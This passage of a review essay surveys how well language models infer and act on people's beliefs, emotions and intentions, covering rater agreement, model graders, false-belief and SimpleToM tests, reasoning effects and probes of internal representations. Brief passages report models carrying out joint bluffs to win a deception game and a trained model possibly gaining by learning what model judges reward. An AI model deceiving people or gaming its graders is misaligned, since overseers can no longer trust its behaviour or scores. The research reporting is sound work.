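Trained raters can judge understanding directly if researchers ask them to. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025), three experts rated 200 conversations in which one person shared a problem and another offered support. The experts answered 21 questions drawn from four existing or new rating schemes. Their median agreement was 0.58, measured with a version of kappa that counts near misses as partial agreement.

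Agreement varied a lot by question. The experts largely agreed about whether a reply encouraged the other person to say more (0.69), which is easy to see in the text. They agreed less about whether it demonstrated understanding by paraphrasing (0.43). The question that matters most for theory of mind, whether the reply communicated an understanding of the person's experiences and feelings, had one of the lowest levels of agreement (0.29).

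Crowdworkers, who do small online tasks for pay, are cheaper, but their median agreement with the experts was only 0.33. They also gave higher average ratings than the experts on 18 of the 21 questions. In 48% of the conversations where the experts found a reply dismissive, at least one crowdworker thought it validated the person's emotions or showed understanding.

Blind pairwise preference is simpler. A rater sees two unlabelled replies to the same post, one by a person and one by a model, and picks the better one, or the one that shows a better understanding of the poster. The comparison includes a human baseline, since a model on a par with people should win about half the time. However, raters may recognise the model's reply from its formatting, and they are still judging replies to someone else's post. A preference also doesn't show whether either reply was any good.

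The original poster can say whether a guess about their feelings was right. A delta doesn't settle that, but researchers could ask the poster whether a reply made them feel understood. Kumar and colleagues had ratings from people who received supportive messages, on six questions such as whether they felt understood. The experts' ratings hardly agreed with the recipients' (0.11), and the crowdworkers' ratings came closer (0.33). Kumar and colleagues warn that recipients and crowdworkers may both have rated generously out of politeness, which would inflate the agreement between them. Still, the experts agreed fairly well with each other about whether a message would make someone feel understood, but barely agreed with the recipients.

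### Language models as graders

Researchers can also have a language model grade replies on any question they write, which is almost as easy as computing a similarity score. The grades are useful only if they match those of people who can do the task well.

Wang, Dsouza and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Scoring of an Open-Response Measure of Advanced Mind-Reading*, checked this with free-text answers from 1,733 people aged 13 to 30, who read ten true stories and explained what someone in each was thinking or feeling. In one story, a woman with sensory needs visits a noisy Halloween attraction and feels self-conscious with her fingers in her ears. An actor playing a ferryman quietly hands her earplugs while staying in character. Participants had to explain why she was glad he stayed in character. The correct answer is that he helped without drawing attention to her, and an answer about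 not spoiling the show for others is wrong. The people who wrote the stories supplied the correct interpretations, and trained coders marked the answers using a detailed guide.

With the guide in its prompt, GPT-4o gave the same mark as the coders 89.4% of the time. After further training on marked answers, it agreed with them 92.8% of the time, with a kappa of 0.83. A grader that always gave the more common mark for each story would be right about 64% of the time on average, and Llama-3.2-3B did no better than this without extra training (64.3%). On the hardest story, only 16.1% of participants answered correctly, so marking every answer incorrect would match the coders 83.9% of the time. Before the further training, GPT-4o matched them only slightly more often, at 87.3%.

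Wang and colleagues also report that GPT-4o usually agreed with the lead coder more than other trained coders did. This is limited evidence because it covers only two coders, on stories where checks had shown their marking drifting from the guide, and GPT-4o did worse than the human coder in three of the nine comparisons.

The researchers say they can't tell whether the models are good at mind-reading or just good at following the guide. One of their results suggests that a grader may need neither skill. They trained a much smaller model, RoBERTa-large, separately for each story and gave it only the participants' answers, without the story, the question or the guide. It still reached 92.0%. It must have learned what correct answers to each story tend to look like, which wouldn't help with a new forum post that has no marked answers.

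Kumar and colleagues tested how well models grade supportive messages, a task closer to rating forum replies because a supportive message has no single correct wording. Their main model grader, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a median agreement of 0.60 with the experts, slightly above the experts' 0.58 with each other. The two figures aren't fully comparable, because the researchers compared the experts with each other in pairs but compared the model with the median of the three experts' ratings, which smooths out differences between individual experts.

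The model did worst at judging whether a reply dismissed the other person's emotions. Its agreement with the experts was 0.17, while the experts' agreement with each other was 0.49. For the post about family loans, this kind of judgement would distinguish a reply that dismisses the brother's feelings from one that takes them seriously. Gemini 2.5 Pro is now an old model, and newer ones may do better. But even a grader that matches the experts perfectly could disagree with the poster, just as the experts disagreed with the recipients.

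Researchers now use model judges in training as well as in testing, which makes the test scores harder to interpret. Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback*, trained a small model with written criticism and scores from a model judge. The model's score on Sotopia, a test in which simulated characters pursue social goals in conversation, rose from 0.277 to 0.470, compared with 0.300 for GPT-5.4. A model judge also produced the Sotopia scores, so some of the gain may come from learning what model judges score highly. Blind human ratings of the same conversations would help show how much.

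## Inferring a writer's emotions, beliefs and intentions from text

Psychological studies have found that people are worse at reading each other than most would guess. A model could match human accuracy and still misread a post's writer more often than not.

### How accurately people read each other

The psychologist William Ickes developed a widely used measure of empathic accuracy. Two people talk while a camera records them. Afterwards, each watches the recording alone, stops it wherever they remember having a thought or feeling, and writes down what it was. Each then watches the recording again, this time paused where the other person stopped it, and guesses what that person wrote. Raters give a guess 0 points if it is essentially different from what the person wrote, 1 if it is similar, and 2 if it is essentially the same.

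empathic accuracy = points earned ÷ maximum possible points × 100

Someone who guesses at 30 moments can earn up to 60 points, so 12 points gives a score of 20%. Two partly correct guesses earn the same points as one fully correct guess, so a score of 20% doesn't have to mean one correct guess in five. Strangers average roughly 20%, while close friends and married couples score around 30% to 35%.

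The people in these studies could see and hear each other, which a forum reader can't. This may matter less than it seems, because Judith Hall and Marianne Schmid Mast (2007), in *Sources of Accuracy in the Empathic Accuracy Paradigm*, gave viewers different combinations of words, voice and picture and found that the words contributed most to accuracy. However, a forum poster has much more time to decide what to reveal than someone talking to a stranger on camera.

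Trying to take another person's perspective doesn't seem to help people judge that person more accurately. *Perspective Mistaking* (Tal Eyal, Mary Steffel and Nicholas Epley, 2018) reports 25 experiments on whether telling people to do this improves their accuracy. The tasks included reading emotions from faces, telling real smiles from fake ones, spotting lies and predicting a spouse's preferences. Most people expected the instruction to help, but it produced no consistent improvement. If anything, it lowered accuracy, and it sometimes made people more confident. They relied less on their own point of view, but what they used instead was no more accurate. In a final experiment, people became more accurate when they could get the other person's view directly, through conversation.

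None of those tasks involved a long written post, where a second reading might reveal clues that a quick reader missed. Even a careful reading would leave some uncertainty, though. The invented post about family loans is consistent with the poster being hurt about the brother, embarrassed at having been naive, or tired of being asked for money.

### Story tests from 2023 to the reasoning models

Most tests of how well language models infer mental states use invented stories, where the author has decided what each character believes. A perfect score is possible on such a test, so a model's score of 95% isn't comparable to the 20% that strangers score when inferring real people's thoughts.

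Michal Kosinski based his 2023 claim on stories of this kind. In the version he published in 2024, GPT-4 solved 75% of 40 false-belief tasks, about as many as six-year-old children. A model got credit for a task only if it also answered several control versions correctly, including some in which the character's belief was true. Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues relied more on worked examples from conversations with GPT-4.

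Tomer Ullman replied to the first version of Kosinski's paper with *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (2023). In one of the original stories, Sam finds a bag full of popcorn labeled "chocolate". GPT-3.5 correctly answered that Sam, who can't see inside, believes the bag contains chocolate. When Ullman made the bag transparent, the model still gave the same answer. He argued that failures like this should outweigh a good average score, since a child who understood the story would not make them.

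In *Testing Theory of Mind in Large Language Models and Humans*, James Strachan and colleagues (2024) gave a wider set of tests to GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and 1,907 people. GPT-4 did as well as people or better on false beliefs, irony, hints and stories about misdirection. It did poorly on faux pas, where a character says something hurtful without knowing it, such as insulting curtains a friend has just bought.

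GPT-4 could tell that the remark was hurtful, but when asked whether the speaker knew the curtains were new, it tended to answer that it couldn't tell from the story. It did much better when the researchers asked whether the speaker was more likely to have known or not, so its first score was low because it avoided committing to an answer. Llama 2 appeared to beat people on the same test, but follow-up stories suggested that it was biased towards answering that characters didn't know things, which happened to be correct on the original test.

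Models had improved a great deal by January 2026, when *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* covered GPT-5, Claude, Grok-3-mini and DeepSeek R1. The researchers also ran Claude with its step-by-step thinking switched off, a fairly direct test of what the thinking adds. One test was Strange Stories, in which the model has to explain why a character says something that isn't literally true.

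Every model gave perfect answers on lies, pretend play, jokes, white lies and misunderstandings. The few mistakes were on sarcasm and double bluff, and GPT-5 made none. Claude did equally well overall with thinking on or off. In one story that caused mistakes, a boy cleaning the kitchen drops a bag of flour, which explodes everywhere. His father walks in and says, "Wow, everything is so clean now!" Claude and Grok-3-mini both raised sarcasm as a possibility but concluded that the father had not yet noticed the flour.

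Thinking made more difference on new stories that the researchers wrote with the same kinds of alteration Ullman used. In one, Jake puts toys in a shoebox, closes it and writes "nike shoes" on the label himself. Without thinking, Claude answered that Jake believed the box contained shoes because the label would "override his memory". When the researchers asked why, Claude corrected its answer and received half marks.

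No model solved the altered stories in which the container was transparent, as in Ullman's version, or those in which the object was on top of something instead of inside it. On the remaining ten stories, Claude scored 100% with thinking and 70% without it. Ten stories is a very small test, but the result is consistent with the researchers' view that reasoning mainly makes a model less likely to be confused by an unusual prompt.

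The researchers' explanation for the two unsolved alterations is less convincing. In one story, Adu leaves a flower on a chest, and while he is out Lin moves it onto a suitcase in the same room. When Adu comes back, he should see it straight away. Every model got this wrong, and the researchers suggest that getting it right requires picturing the room. But Claude's summary of its own reasoning described the story as a "classic false belief task", which makes it seem more likely that the model recognised a familiar type of story and stopped checking the details. The researchers considered this explanation but preferred their own. They report no human scores on the altered stories, so it's unclear how many people would get them wrong.

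If models make mistakes because they recognise a type, they could also misread forum posts. A model might classify the family loans post as a common dispute about money between relatives and overlook the line about the weather.

### Whether step-by-step reasoning helps

A month later, *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2026) reported a much less favourable result for reasoning models. It compared nine models on three sets of multiple-choice questions. HiToM has stories about objects that people move around, with questions about what one character thinks another thinks, nested up to four levels deep. ToMATO uses conversations between two characters. ToMBench covers a wide range of mental states in short scenes.

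The table gives the proportion of correct answers for four pairs of models. For the two Qwen models, the pair is the same model with reasoning off and on.

| Without reasoning → with reasoning | HiToM | ToMATO | ToMBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o3 | 0.607 → 0.747 | 0.822 → 0.817 | 0.797 → 0.818 |
| DeepSeek V3 → DeepSeek R1 | 0.694 → 0.549 | 0.782 → 0.749 | 0.763 → 0.801 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.558 → 0.481 | 0.705 → 0.648 | 0.674 → 0.729 |
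| Qwen3-32B | 0.586 → 0.680 | 0.732 → 0.714 | 0.754 → 0.775 |

Reasoning models did better in every pair on ToMBench, worse in every pair on ToMATO, and had mixed results on HiToM. DeepSeek R1 was in both the January study and this one, so differences in model quality can't be the whole explanation. The model that gave almost perfect answers on Strange Stories got only 55% on HiToM.

Gong and colleagues suggest that long deliberation is harmful in social reasoning. A model can check each step of a mathematical solution before going on to the next, but it can't check a guess about someone's motives this way, so more thinking can add noise and lead it to abandon a correct first answer. Several of their results fit this explanation. R1's wrong answers on HiToM were mostly very long, with a peak at 8,000 to 10,000 characters. Raising o3's reasoning effort from the lowest setting to the highest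 reduced its score from 0.838 to 0.693. Cutting Qwen3-8B's thinking off at 1,500 tokens and making it answer raised its score from 0.481 to 0.706.

Another possible explanation is that some models ran out of room to answer. The researchers limited each model's output to 2,048 tokens wherever they could, or roughly 8,000 characters at about four characters per token. R1's wrong answers become more common at about that length, so some may be wrong only because the model reached the limit before giving an answer. Making Qwen3-8B stop reasoning at 1,500 tokens would then help because it left space for the answer. The limit might also explain o3's decline, if it applied to o3's hidden reasoning. Rerunning the test with a much higher limit would be a fairly easy way to settle this.

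Earlier results from Hyunwoo Kim and colleagues, cited in the January study, are also evidence that more thinking does not always hurt performance. On FANToM, a test about who knows what in a conversation, OpenAI's o1 answered every question about a story correctly for 28.3% of stories at low reasoning effort and 37.9% at high effort. GPT-4o did so for 11.1%.

However, average scores can hide a bias toward one kind of answer. In the same data, one test used reworded Sally-Anne stories in which the character's belief was either false or true. GPT-4o got 38.5% of the false-belief questions and 80.5% of the true-belief questions right, while o1-preview got 100% and 36%. o1-preview had the higher average (68.0% against 59.5%), but it seems to have gained partly by answering as if characters were mistaken. At high reasoning effort, o3-mini got 99.5% of the false-belief questions right but only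 28.5% of the true-belief ones. Not every reasoning model showed this bias, and o1 improved on true beliefs as its reasoning effort increased.

Someone answering a forum post would make the equivalent mistake by finding a hidden meaning in everything. A person who writes "It isn't about the money" may be hiding hurt feelings or telling the truth. Ullman's alterations show when a model misses what a character can see, but models also need to be tested on people who mean what they say.

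The answer options also seem to affect scores. HiToM questions list about fifteen containers as options. When Gong and colleagues removed the list, R1's score rose from 0.549 to 0.691, and Qwen3-8B's score with reasoning on rose from 0.481 to 0.629. With reasoning off, Qwen3-8B's score fell from 0.557 to 0.510. The researchers read the models' reasoning and concluded that the lists led them to try to justify each option instead of following the story. The output limit may have contributed here too, because a model that doesn't go through fifteen containers will probably finish sooner.

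This result may not extend to open-ended replies, even though they have no options either. The answer to a HiToM question is the name of a container mentioned in the story, whereas a poster's motive usually appears nowhere in the post. Gong and colleagues tried a version of the method in which models thought first and saw the options afterwards. It helped on HiToM but not on ToMATO or ToMBench, because the models often arrived at a reasonable guess that wasn't among the options. One ToMBench question is why a girl at a playground smiles at her friend. A model decided that the two were probably agreeing to go to the park, which the story allowed but the options didn't include. One of the options was an offer to make new friends together.

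The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Thinking adds little when a story is short and familiar, because models already get it right. It helps when a detail has been changed to mislead them. It can hurt when a model runs out of space, is confused by a list of options or starts to look for a trick. Gong and colleagues recommend adjusting the amount of thinking to the question, noting that on the hardest HiToM questions, Qwen3-32B answered 49 correctly only with reasoning on and 39 only with it off. Some of that difference must be luck, however. Both versions answered the same 58 of the 240 questions correctly, and about 43 would be expected if their successes were unrelated.

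All of these models are now old, and current ones have more of everything, including reasoning training. The warnings about options, output limits and true beliefs also apply to tests of newer models.

### Emotions

Models do well on the emotional-intelligence tests that psychologists give to people. A typical question describes a person's situation at work or with friends and asks what the person probably feels or what would be best to do. In *Large Language Models Are Proficient in Solving and Creating Emotional Intelligence Tests* (2025), Katja Schlegel and colleagues gave five such tests to six models, including GPT-4, o1 and DeepSeek V3. The models averaged 81%, while people averaged 56% in the studies that originally validated the tests.

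These tests measure whether someone knows which emotions a situation usually causes. A person who loses a job through no fault of their own will probably be angry or sad, and a model trained on millions of accounts of job losses should be able to predict that. But the person who posted about family loans may not feel what people usually feel in that situation.

*Human-like Affective Cognition in Foundation Models* (2024), by Kanishk Gandhi and colleagues, compared models' answers with the judgements of 567 people instead of an expert's answer key. Its 1,280 scenarios tested reasoning about how events, people's interpretations of them, and people's emotions are related. GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with people at least as well as people agreed with each other. In some conditions, a model predicted the most common human answer better than the average participant did. Step-by-step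 reasoning helped all three models. But because the characters were invented, the most common human answer was the only standard available, so the results show only how well models predict what observers will think.

In the comparison closest to a forum post, Jiayi Li and colleagues (2025) asked people which emotions they had expressed in their own writing, then compared their answers with the labels that human readers and language models gave the same texts (*Can Third-Parties Read Our Emotions?*). Neither group reproduced the writers' labels reliably, but the models did better than the human readers in almost every comparison. Readers demographically similar to the writer did better than other readers, and telling the models about the writer's demographics helped them slightly.

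This is probably the strongest evidence that models can equal or beat ordinary readers at identifying a stranger's emotion from text, but it also shows that doing so guarantees little. The 2024 ChangeMyView study labelled each post with a single emotion, using a classifier from this same tradition of third-party labels.

In Gong and colleagues' study, reasoning had mixed effects on emotion scores. On ToMBench, it raised the score in all four model pairs, by between 0.024 and 0.048. On ToMATO, o3 scored 0.865 and GPT-4o scored 0.830, but R1 and Qwen3-8B did worse than their counterparts without reasoning.

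One of the ToMATO conversations shows why such scores are hard to interpret. Ethan, who owns a restaurant, tells his friend Liam that he is fine and just busy. Liam answers that after years of friendship he can tell something is wrong. One option is that Liam is frustrated that Ethan isn't being open and worries that he is hiding something. Another is that Liam is anxious about raising a sensitive subject but wants to help. Liam could easily feel both. The characters in ToMATO are also language models playing roles, so the test measures how well one model identifies the state of mind another model gave its character.

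### Intentions

Intentions are harder to test than beliefs, because the same action can serve different purposes. The January study's data include MMToM-QA, a test in which models read about a character's movements around a home and work out what the character either believes or is trying to achieve. The o1-preview model answered 96% of the belief questions and 51% of the goal questions correctly, while R1 got 73.5% and 24.5%. The best result on goals was 60.2%, from o1 at medium effort.

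On questions about the intentions of ToMATO's characters, reasoning models did worse than their non-reasoning counterparts in all four pairs. For Qwen3-8B, the score fell from 0.741 to 0.642. On ToMBench the differences were small, and neither type of model was consistently better. Gong and colleagues found that models sometimes made mistakes by applying a generic script. In one case, a model decided that a conversation looked like a negotiation and concluded that the other party must be cautious, although nothing in the conversation supported this. A model that treats every ChangeMyView post as the opening of a debate could make the same error, since some people post because they are upset or want support for a decision they have already made.

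Games provide a clearer test because the rules fix each player's goal. In *Inferring Latent Intentions*, Quan, Xiong and colleagues (2026) had language models play a six-player word game. Five players receive the same word, such as "banana", and the sixth, the spy, receives a different one, such as "apple". Nobody, including the spy, is told who the spy is. Each player describes their word in one sentence without lying, and then everyone votes to eliminate a suspect. The spy wins by lasting until only two players remain.

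Quan and colleagues compared three methods of using the same models. In the first, a model went straight from the descriptions to its own description or vote. In the second, it first worked out who was probably the spy, including whether it might be the spy itself. The third method added a guess at the other side's word and a theorem prover, a program that checks logical arguments. Models using the third method won 17.08% of their games as the spy. The reported improvements imply win rates of about 13.8% for the second method and 9.6% for the first.

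If the votes were random and never tied, a spy would survive four eliminations a third of the time. The lower win rates therefore suggest that the other players were quite good at spotting the spy. These models, the strongest of which was GPT-4o, clearly did better when they had to infer things about other players as an explicit step. But "intention" here means little more than which of two sides a player is on. The rules also forbid lying, and all the players were models.

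Newer models can cope with games that do allow lying. In *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win*, Patel (2026) had them play many matches of Blood on the Clocktower, a relative of Werewolf and Mafia. Only the evil players know who their teammates are, so the good players have to use what others claim and how they vote to work out who is working together. Patel describes models carrying out elaborate joint bluffs and other models reasoning together to expose them, though the models were weaker at strategy over a long game. These matches were also between models, so they don't directly measure how well a model reads a person, and people may reveal their deception in different ways.

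In a game run by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), people and 35 models tried to infer a hidden personal fact from conversation. The institute has also studied how well models predict people's goals and intentions. *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) reports that AISI's wider research on human influence includes dozens of studies with over 80,000 participants. The game has two advantages over a story test. The fact is true or false regardless of what observers think, and the human players provide a baseline under the same rules. But the game still differs from reading a forum post, because a fact about someone's life is easier to confirm than a feeling the person half denies, and a conversation can supply clues that a single post does not.

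### Representations inside the model

A correct answer doesn't show how the model reached it. *A Survey of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (Nguyen, 2025) therefore treats behaviour and internal representation as separate lines of evidence. To look for a representation, researchers record a model's activations (the numbers it computes as it reads a text). They then train a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict something from the activations, such as whether a character knows that a marble has been moved. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain that information. The model may not be using it, so researchers also change the activations and see whether the output changes.

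Wentao Zhu, Zhining Zhang and Yizhou Wang showed in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024) that probes of language models' activations could detect whether a belief was true from a character's point of view, separately from whether it was true in the story. Changing those activations greatly affected the models' scores on theory of mind questions.

Nikhil Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, identified more of the mechanism. They gave the model short stories in which two characters each change the state of an object, sometimes without seeing what the other does. As the model reads, it tags each character, object and state by order of appearance. When asked what a character believes, it uses these tags to look back and retrieve the right state. If the story adds that one character can see the other, the model creates another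 tag linking them and uses it to update what the first character believes. The researchers could predictably change the model's answers by altering the tags.

This is a real method for keeping track of beliefs, and it is evidence against the idea that models only repeat familiar answers. But it is for stories that state outright who did what and who saw it, so nobody has to guess. The family loans post never states that the poster is hurt, so a lookback of this kind would have nothing to retrieve.

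Ala Tak and colleagues studied how several families of models identify the emotion in a description of an event in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models* (2025). They found that the relevant processing was concentrated in particular parts of the network. They then drew on appraisal theory, the theory that an emotion depends on how a person interprets an event. For example, someone who blames another person for a loss tends to feel angry, while someone who takes the blame tends to feel guilty. When the researchers changed the model's internal representation of such interpretations, the emotion in its output shifted roughly as the theory predicts.

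In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024), Yida Chen and colleagues found that Llama2-Chat-13B, one of the three models in the 2024 ChangeMyView study, held internal estimates of a user's age, gender, education and social class. Changing these estimates changed the model's answers to the same question. These traits are fairly stable, and a model could infer many of them from vocabulary alone, so the finding doesn't show that it would form and use similar estimates of a passing emotion or a motive.

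The same technique could show whether a model takes the poster's state of mind into account when the prompt doesn't mention it, a question Amirizaniani and colleagues left open. Researchers would give a model the family loans post, look for a representation of the poster's hurt, and weaken that representation before the model replied. If the replies stopped mentioning the brother, the model had been using its inference that the poster was hurt. If they stayed the same, the model had either not made the inference or made it without acting on it, as many models do on other tests.

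## Using what has been inferred about a person

A writer can work out what a reader feels and still fail to take it into account. For example, a model might answer "hurt" when asked how the person who wrote the family loans post feels about the brother, then write a reply about contracts anyway. Researchers test for this with two kinds of question about the same situation. Explicit questions are directly about what someone believes, feels or intends. Applied questions require the model to use that mental state, for example to predict what the person will do.

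Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) built *SimpleToM* to test both whether a model can infer what a person knows and whether it can use that inference. They had language models write 3,600 two-sentence stories and kept the 1,147 that all three human checkers approved. In one story, Mary takes a can of Pringles to a supermarket checkout, and the chips inside are mouldy. The explicit question asks whether Mary is likely to know about the mould. One applied question asks whether she will pay or report the mould, and another tells the model that she paid and asks whether that was reasonable. Mary can't see into the can, so the correct answers are that she doesn't know about the mould, that she will pay, and that paying was reasonable.

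### The explicit-to-applied gap

*Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, published in October 2026, subtracts one score from the other:

gap = accuracy on explicit questions − accuracy on applied questions

On the SimpleToM stories, Llama-3.1-8B correctly answered 99.4% of the questions about what people knew, 28.9% of those about what they would do, and 26.2% of those about whether they had acted reasonably. Both applied scores are much worse than guessing would produce, and their average, about 27.5%, is 71.9 percentage points below the first score. An average over all three kinds of question would obscure this gap, because it would be 51.5%, close to the score of a model that guessed throughout.

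The study tested three fairly small open models. Three of its four datasets have both kinds of question (HiToM, the fourth, does not).

| Dataset | Model | Explicit (%) | Applied (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleToM | Qwen-2.5-7B | 83.4 | 62.4 | 21.0 |
| SimpleToM | Llama-3.1-8B | 99.4 | 27.5 | 71.9 |
| SimpleToM | GPT-oss-20B | 100.0 | 36.4 | 63.6 |
| OpenToM | Qwen-2.5-7B | 46.5 | 38.0 | 8.5 |
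| OpenToM | Llama-3.1-8B | 46.1 | 40.9 | 5.2 |
| OpenToM | GPT-oss-20B | 35.1 | 35.9 | −0.8 |
| DynToM | Qwen-2.5-7B | 30.5 | 37.8 | −7.3 |
| DynToM | Llama-3.1-8B | 29.6 | 15.9 | 13.7 |
| DynToM | GPT-oss-20B | 16.6 | 11.7 | 4.9 |

A small gap between the two scores is a good sign only if both are high. GPT-oss-20B has almost no gap on OpenToM because it did badly on both kinds of question. OpenToM's explicit questions ask whether a character's attitude is negative, neutral or positive, so guessing would score about 33%, and the model scored 35.1%. A model that scored 95% on both kinds would have a similar gap, so the study recommends always publishing the two scores separately.

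The gap also measures different things on different datasets. In one OpenToM story, Amir likes scarves and watches Diego move one from a basket into a donation bin. The explicit question is how Amir feels about this, and the applied question is how full the basket is now from Amir's perspective. DynToM follows two characters through five scenes, and its applied questions include how a character's belief changes from scene to scene. None of these applied questions is about what someone will do. The large gaps are on SimpleToM, the only one of these datasets that tests the step from a mental state to an action.

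The study considers two explanations for the gap. The models may lack some of the reasoning needed to get from a belief to a prediction, or they may have the relevant social knowledge but not use it unless prompted. Llama's results on questions about behaviour favour the second explanation. When the researchers put the model's own answer about what the person knew back into the prompt, its accuracy rose from 28.9% to 63.2%. But on questions about reasonableness, the same reminder raised it only from 26.2% to 34.0%.

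DynToM gives some support to the first explanation. The researchers gave the models a table of the correct beliefs, emotions, intentions and actions for every scene, but Qwen still got only 42.2% of all the questions right, and Llama got 22.0%. GPT-oss-20B got 14.5%, which is no better than guessing when each question has seven or eight options. One recurring pattern in the remaining errors is that a model predicts from what is true in the story instead of what the character knows. The study doesn't settle which explanation is right, and it doesn't cover large models or free text.

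### Larger and newer models on SimpleToM

Gu and colleagues tested 21 models, adding newer ones in later versions of their paper. The table shows five of them, with the gap calculated as above.

| Model | What the person knows (%) | What they will do (%) | Whether it was reasonable (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6 | 49.5 | 15.3 | 63.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9 | 67.0 | 24.9 | 52.0 |
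| o1-preview | 95.6 | 84.1 | 59.5 | 23.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3 | 73.8 | 65.8 | 27.5 |
| GPT-5 | 98.5 | 64.4 | 40.0 | 46.3 |

Reasoning models generally did better, but scores did not improve steadily over time. GPT-5 came out almost a year after o1-preview and did worse on both kinds of applied question. The full version of o1 also did worse than o1-preview, scoring 58.8% and 32.5%, and a higher reasoning effort setting added less than two points to either score. GPT-5, the newest model in these results, is no longer current, so today's models may have closed the gap.

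Gu and colleagues collected human answers to 150 questions about 50 of the stories as a baseline. People's accuracy fell much less than the models' from one kind of question to the next. The sample is small, but the result isn't surprising because the stories are simple.

But one weakness of the design is that the person in every story doesn't know the important fact, so the right answer to the explicit question is always "no", and the right answer to the last question is always that the action was reasonable. A model that tended to answer negatively would get a perfect score on the explicit question and zero on the last without reasoning about Mary. GPT-oss-20B came close to this in the October 2026 study, with 100.0% and 3.1%.

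Gu and colleagues left out stories in which the person does know, correctly noting that a model could get those right from the facts alone. But such stories would have exposed a model that always says "no". The questions about behaviour are better evidence because they offer two actions rather than approval and disapproval, though a model trained to be cautious might still choose the action that sounds safer.

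### Whether the gap is only a lack of common sense

Predicting that Mary will pay requires knowing that shoppers pay for food they believe is fine, as well as understanding her state of mind. According to the October 2026 study, applied questions require contextual, common-sense or causal knowledge in addition to an understanding of mental states. A model could therefore infer a person's mental state correctly and still answer these questions wrongly.

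Some of the SimpleToM results fit this objection. Scores for predicting behaviour varied widely between types of story, while scores for identifying what people knew stayed near 100%, so something besides recognising ignorance must have affected the behaviour scores. For example, models predicted behaviour unusually well in stories about healthcare products, which Gu and colleagues think may be due to safety training. They also argue that judging an action requires predicting it first, which would make judgement the harder task. But Qwen-2.5-7B scored 74.0% on judgement and 50.7% on behaviour in the October 2026 study, so the two tasks probably depend on partly separate knowledge or habits.

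However, missing common sense does not explain the strongest models' errors well. When Gu and colleagues reminded Claude 3.5 Sonnet of its own answer about what the person knew, its accuracy rose from 67.0% to 96.9% on behaviour questions and from 24.9% to 84.1% on judgement questions. The reminder contained nothing about how shoppers behave, so the model must already have known that. Claude, GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B averaged between 94% and 97% across the three kinds of question when given both a reminder and an instruction to think about what each person is aware of. A reminder also hints at what the test is about, so these scores don't show that the models would use this knowledge unaided.

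The very low scores also count against the objection. A model that had learned nothing about how shoppers behave should guess and be right about half the time. Llama-3.1-405B got 10.0% on judgement, so it consistently gave the answer that would be right if the person had known. Gu and colleagues tried several rewordings of the judgement question on three models, and no score exceeded 30%.

A test with coloured blocks separates the two explanations more clearly. In *Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested nine models that can process images on a version of the Director Task, which psychologists use with children and adults. The model sees three blocks on a table, but a partition hides the largest from a "director" on the far side. When the director asks for the largest block to be moved, they can only mean the medium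 one, which is the larger of the two they can see.

The models correctly identified which blocks the director could see 71.3% of the time, but chose the right block to move only 12.0% of the time. They usually picked the hidden one. Seven of the nine models never chose correctly, while Gemini 3.0 Pro always did. The researchers then tested seven of the models on versions in which the director could see every block. All seven got at least 11 of 12 scenes right, so they had no trouble understanding the request or comparing sizes. Their errors in the original version came from failing to take the director's view into account.

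People make this mistake too. In earlier studies with similar tasks, adults scored about 44 percentage points lower when acting on the director's view than when reporting it, compared with 59 points for the models. The comparison is rough because the tasks weren't identical, but it means that a gap between reporting a view and acting on it is not in itself a sign that language models are unlike people. Measuring how much of the gap people share requires a human baseline.

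### Literal and functional theory of mind

In *Position*, Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024) introduced the distinction between literal theory of mind (predicting what someone will do) and functional theory of mind (adapting to it). *Agentic Large Language Models* later adopted this distinction. They argue that psychologists can test prediction alone because they expect a person who predicts well to act on the prediction, but that nobody can assume this of a language model.

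Their main experiment is 100 rounds of rock, paper, scissors against an opponent that always makes the same move. A player who notices that the opponent always plays rock should play paper from then on. Winning a round earns 1 point, a draw 0 and a loss −1. Riemer and colleagues measured how far a model fell short of perfect play:

regret per round = (points from the best possible play − points earned) ÷ number of rounds

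Perfect play has a regret of 0, and random play has a regret of about 1. Llama-2-70B predicted the opponent's next move correctly 96.8% of the time, but its regret was 0.97. If it had played the winning reply to each of its predictions, its regret would have been 0.05. Mixtral, the best of the models in this first experiment, predicted equally well and had a regret of 0.54. Playing all three moves about equally is the safest strategy against an unknown opponent, but it makes no use of what the model has learned about this one. The equivalent on ChangeMyView would be a balanced, all-purpose reply to a poster who has explained what bothers them.

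The result is less clearly about theory of mind than the name suggests. After 20 rounds of "rock", predicting another "rock" only takes continuing a pattern, which is what language models are trained to do. A simple program that counts past moves predicted correctly 97.4% of the time. The models' failure to act on their predictions may also have little to do with other minds. When the researchers told Llama-3-70B the opponent's actual next move, its regret was still 0.24, about three times that of a simple learning program. The model had nothing left to infer about the opponent, so the remaining errors must have a more general cause. Riemer and colleagues suspect that the models have difficulty reasoning over a long record of earlier rounds.

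A small reasoning model, distilled from DeepSeek-R1, showed the opposite pattern. It played almost perfectly, with a regret of 0.07, but predicted the opponent's move only 63.7% of the time. Against an opponent that reacted to earlier moves, its regret rose to 0.91. A model can therefore be good at either playing or predicting without being good at the other, and one that adapts well to a person might be unable to describe that person accurately.

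*EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on a more demanding kind of cooperation. Two or more agents, all run by a language model, share a simulated house. Each has information the others lack, can enter only some rooms and can send only a few messages. The agents succeed if the right objects end up in the right places, and afterwards each answers questions about what another agent knows.

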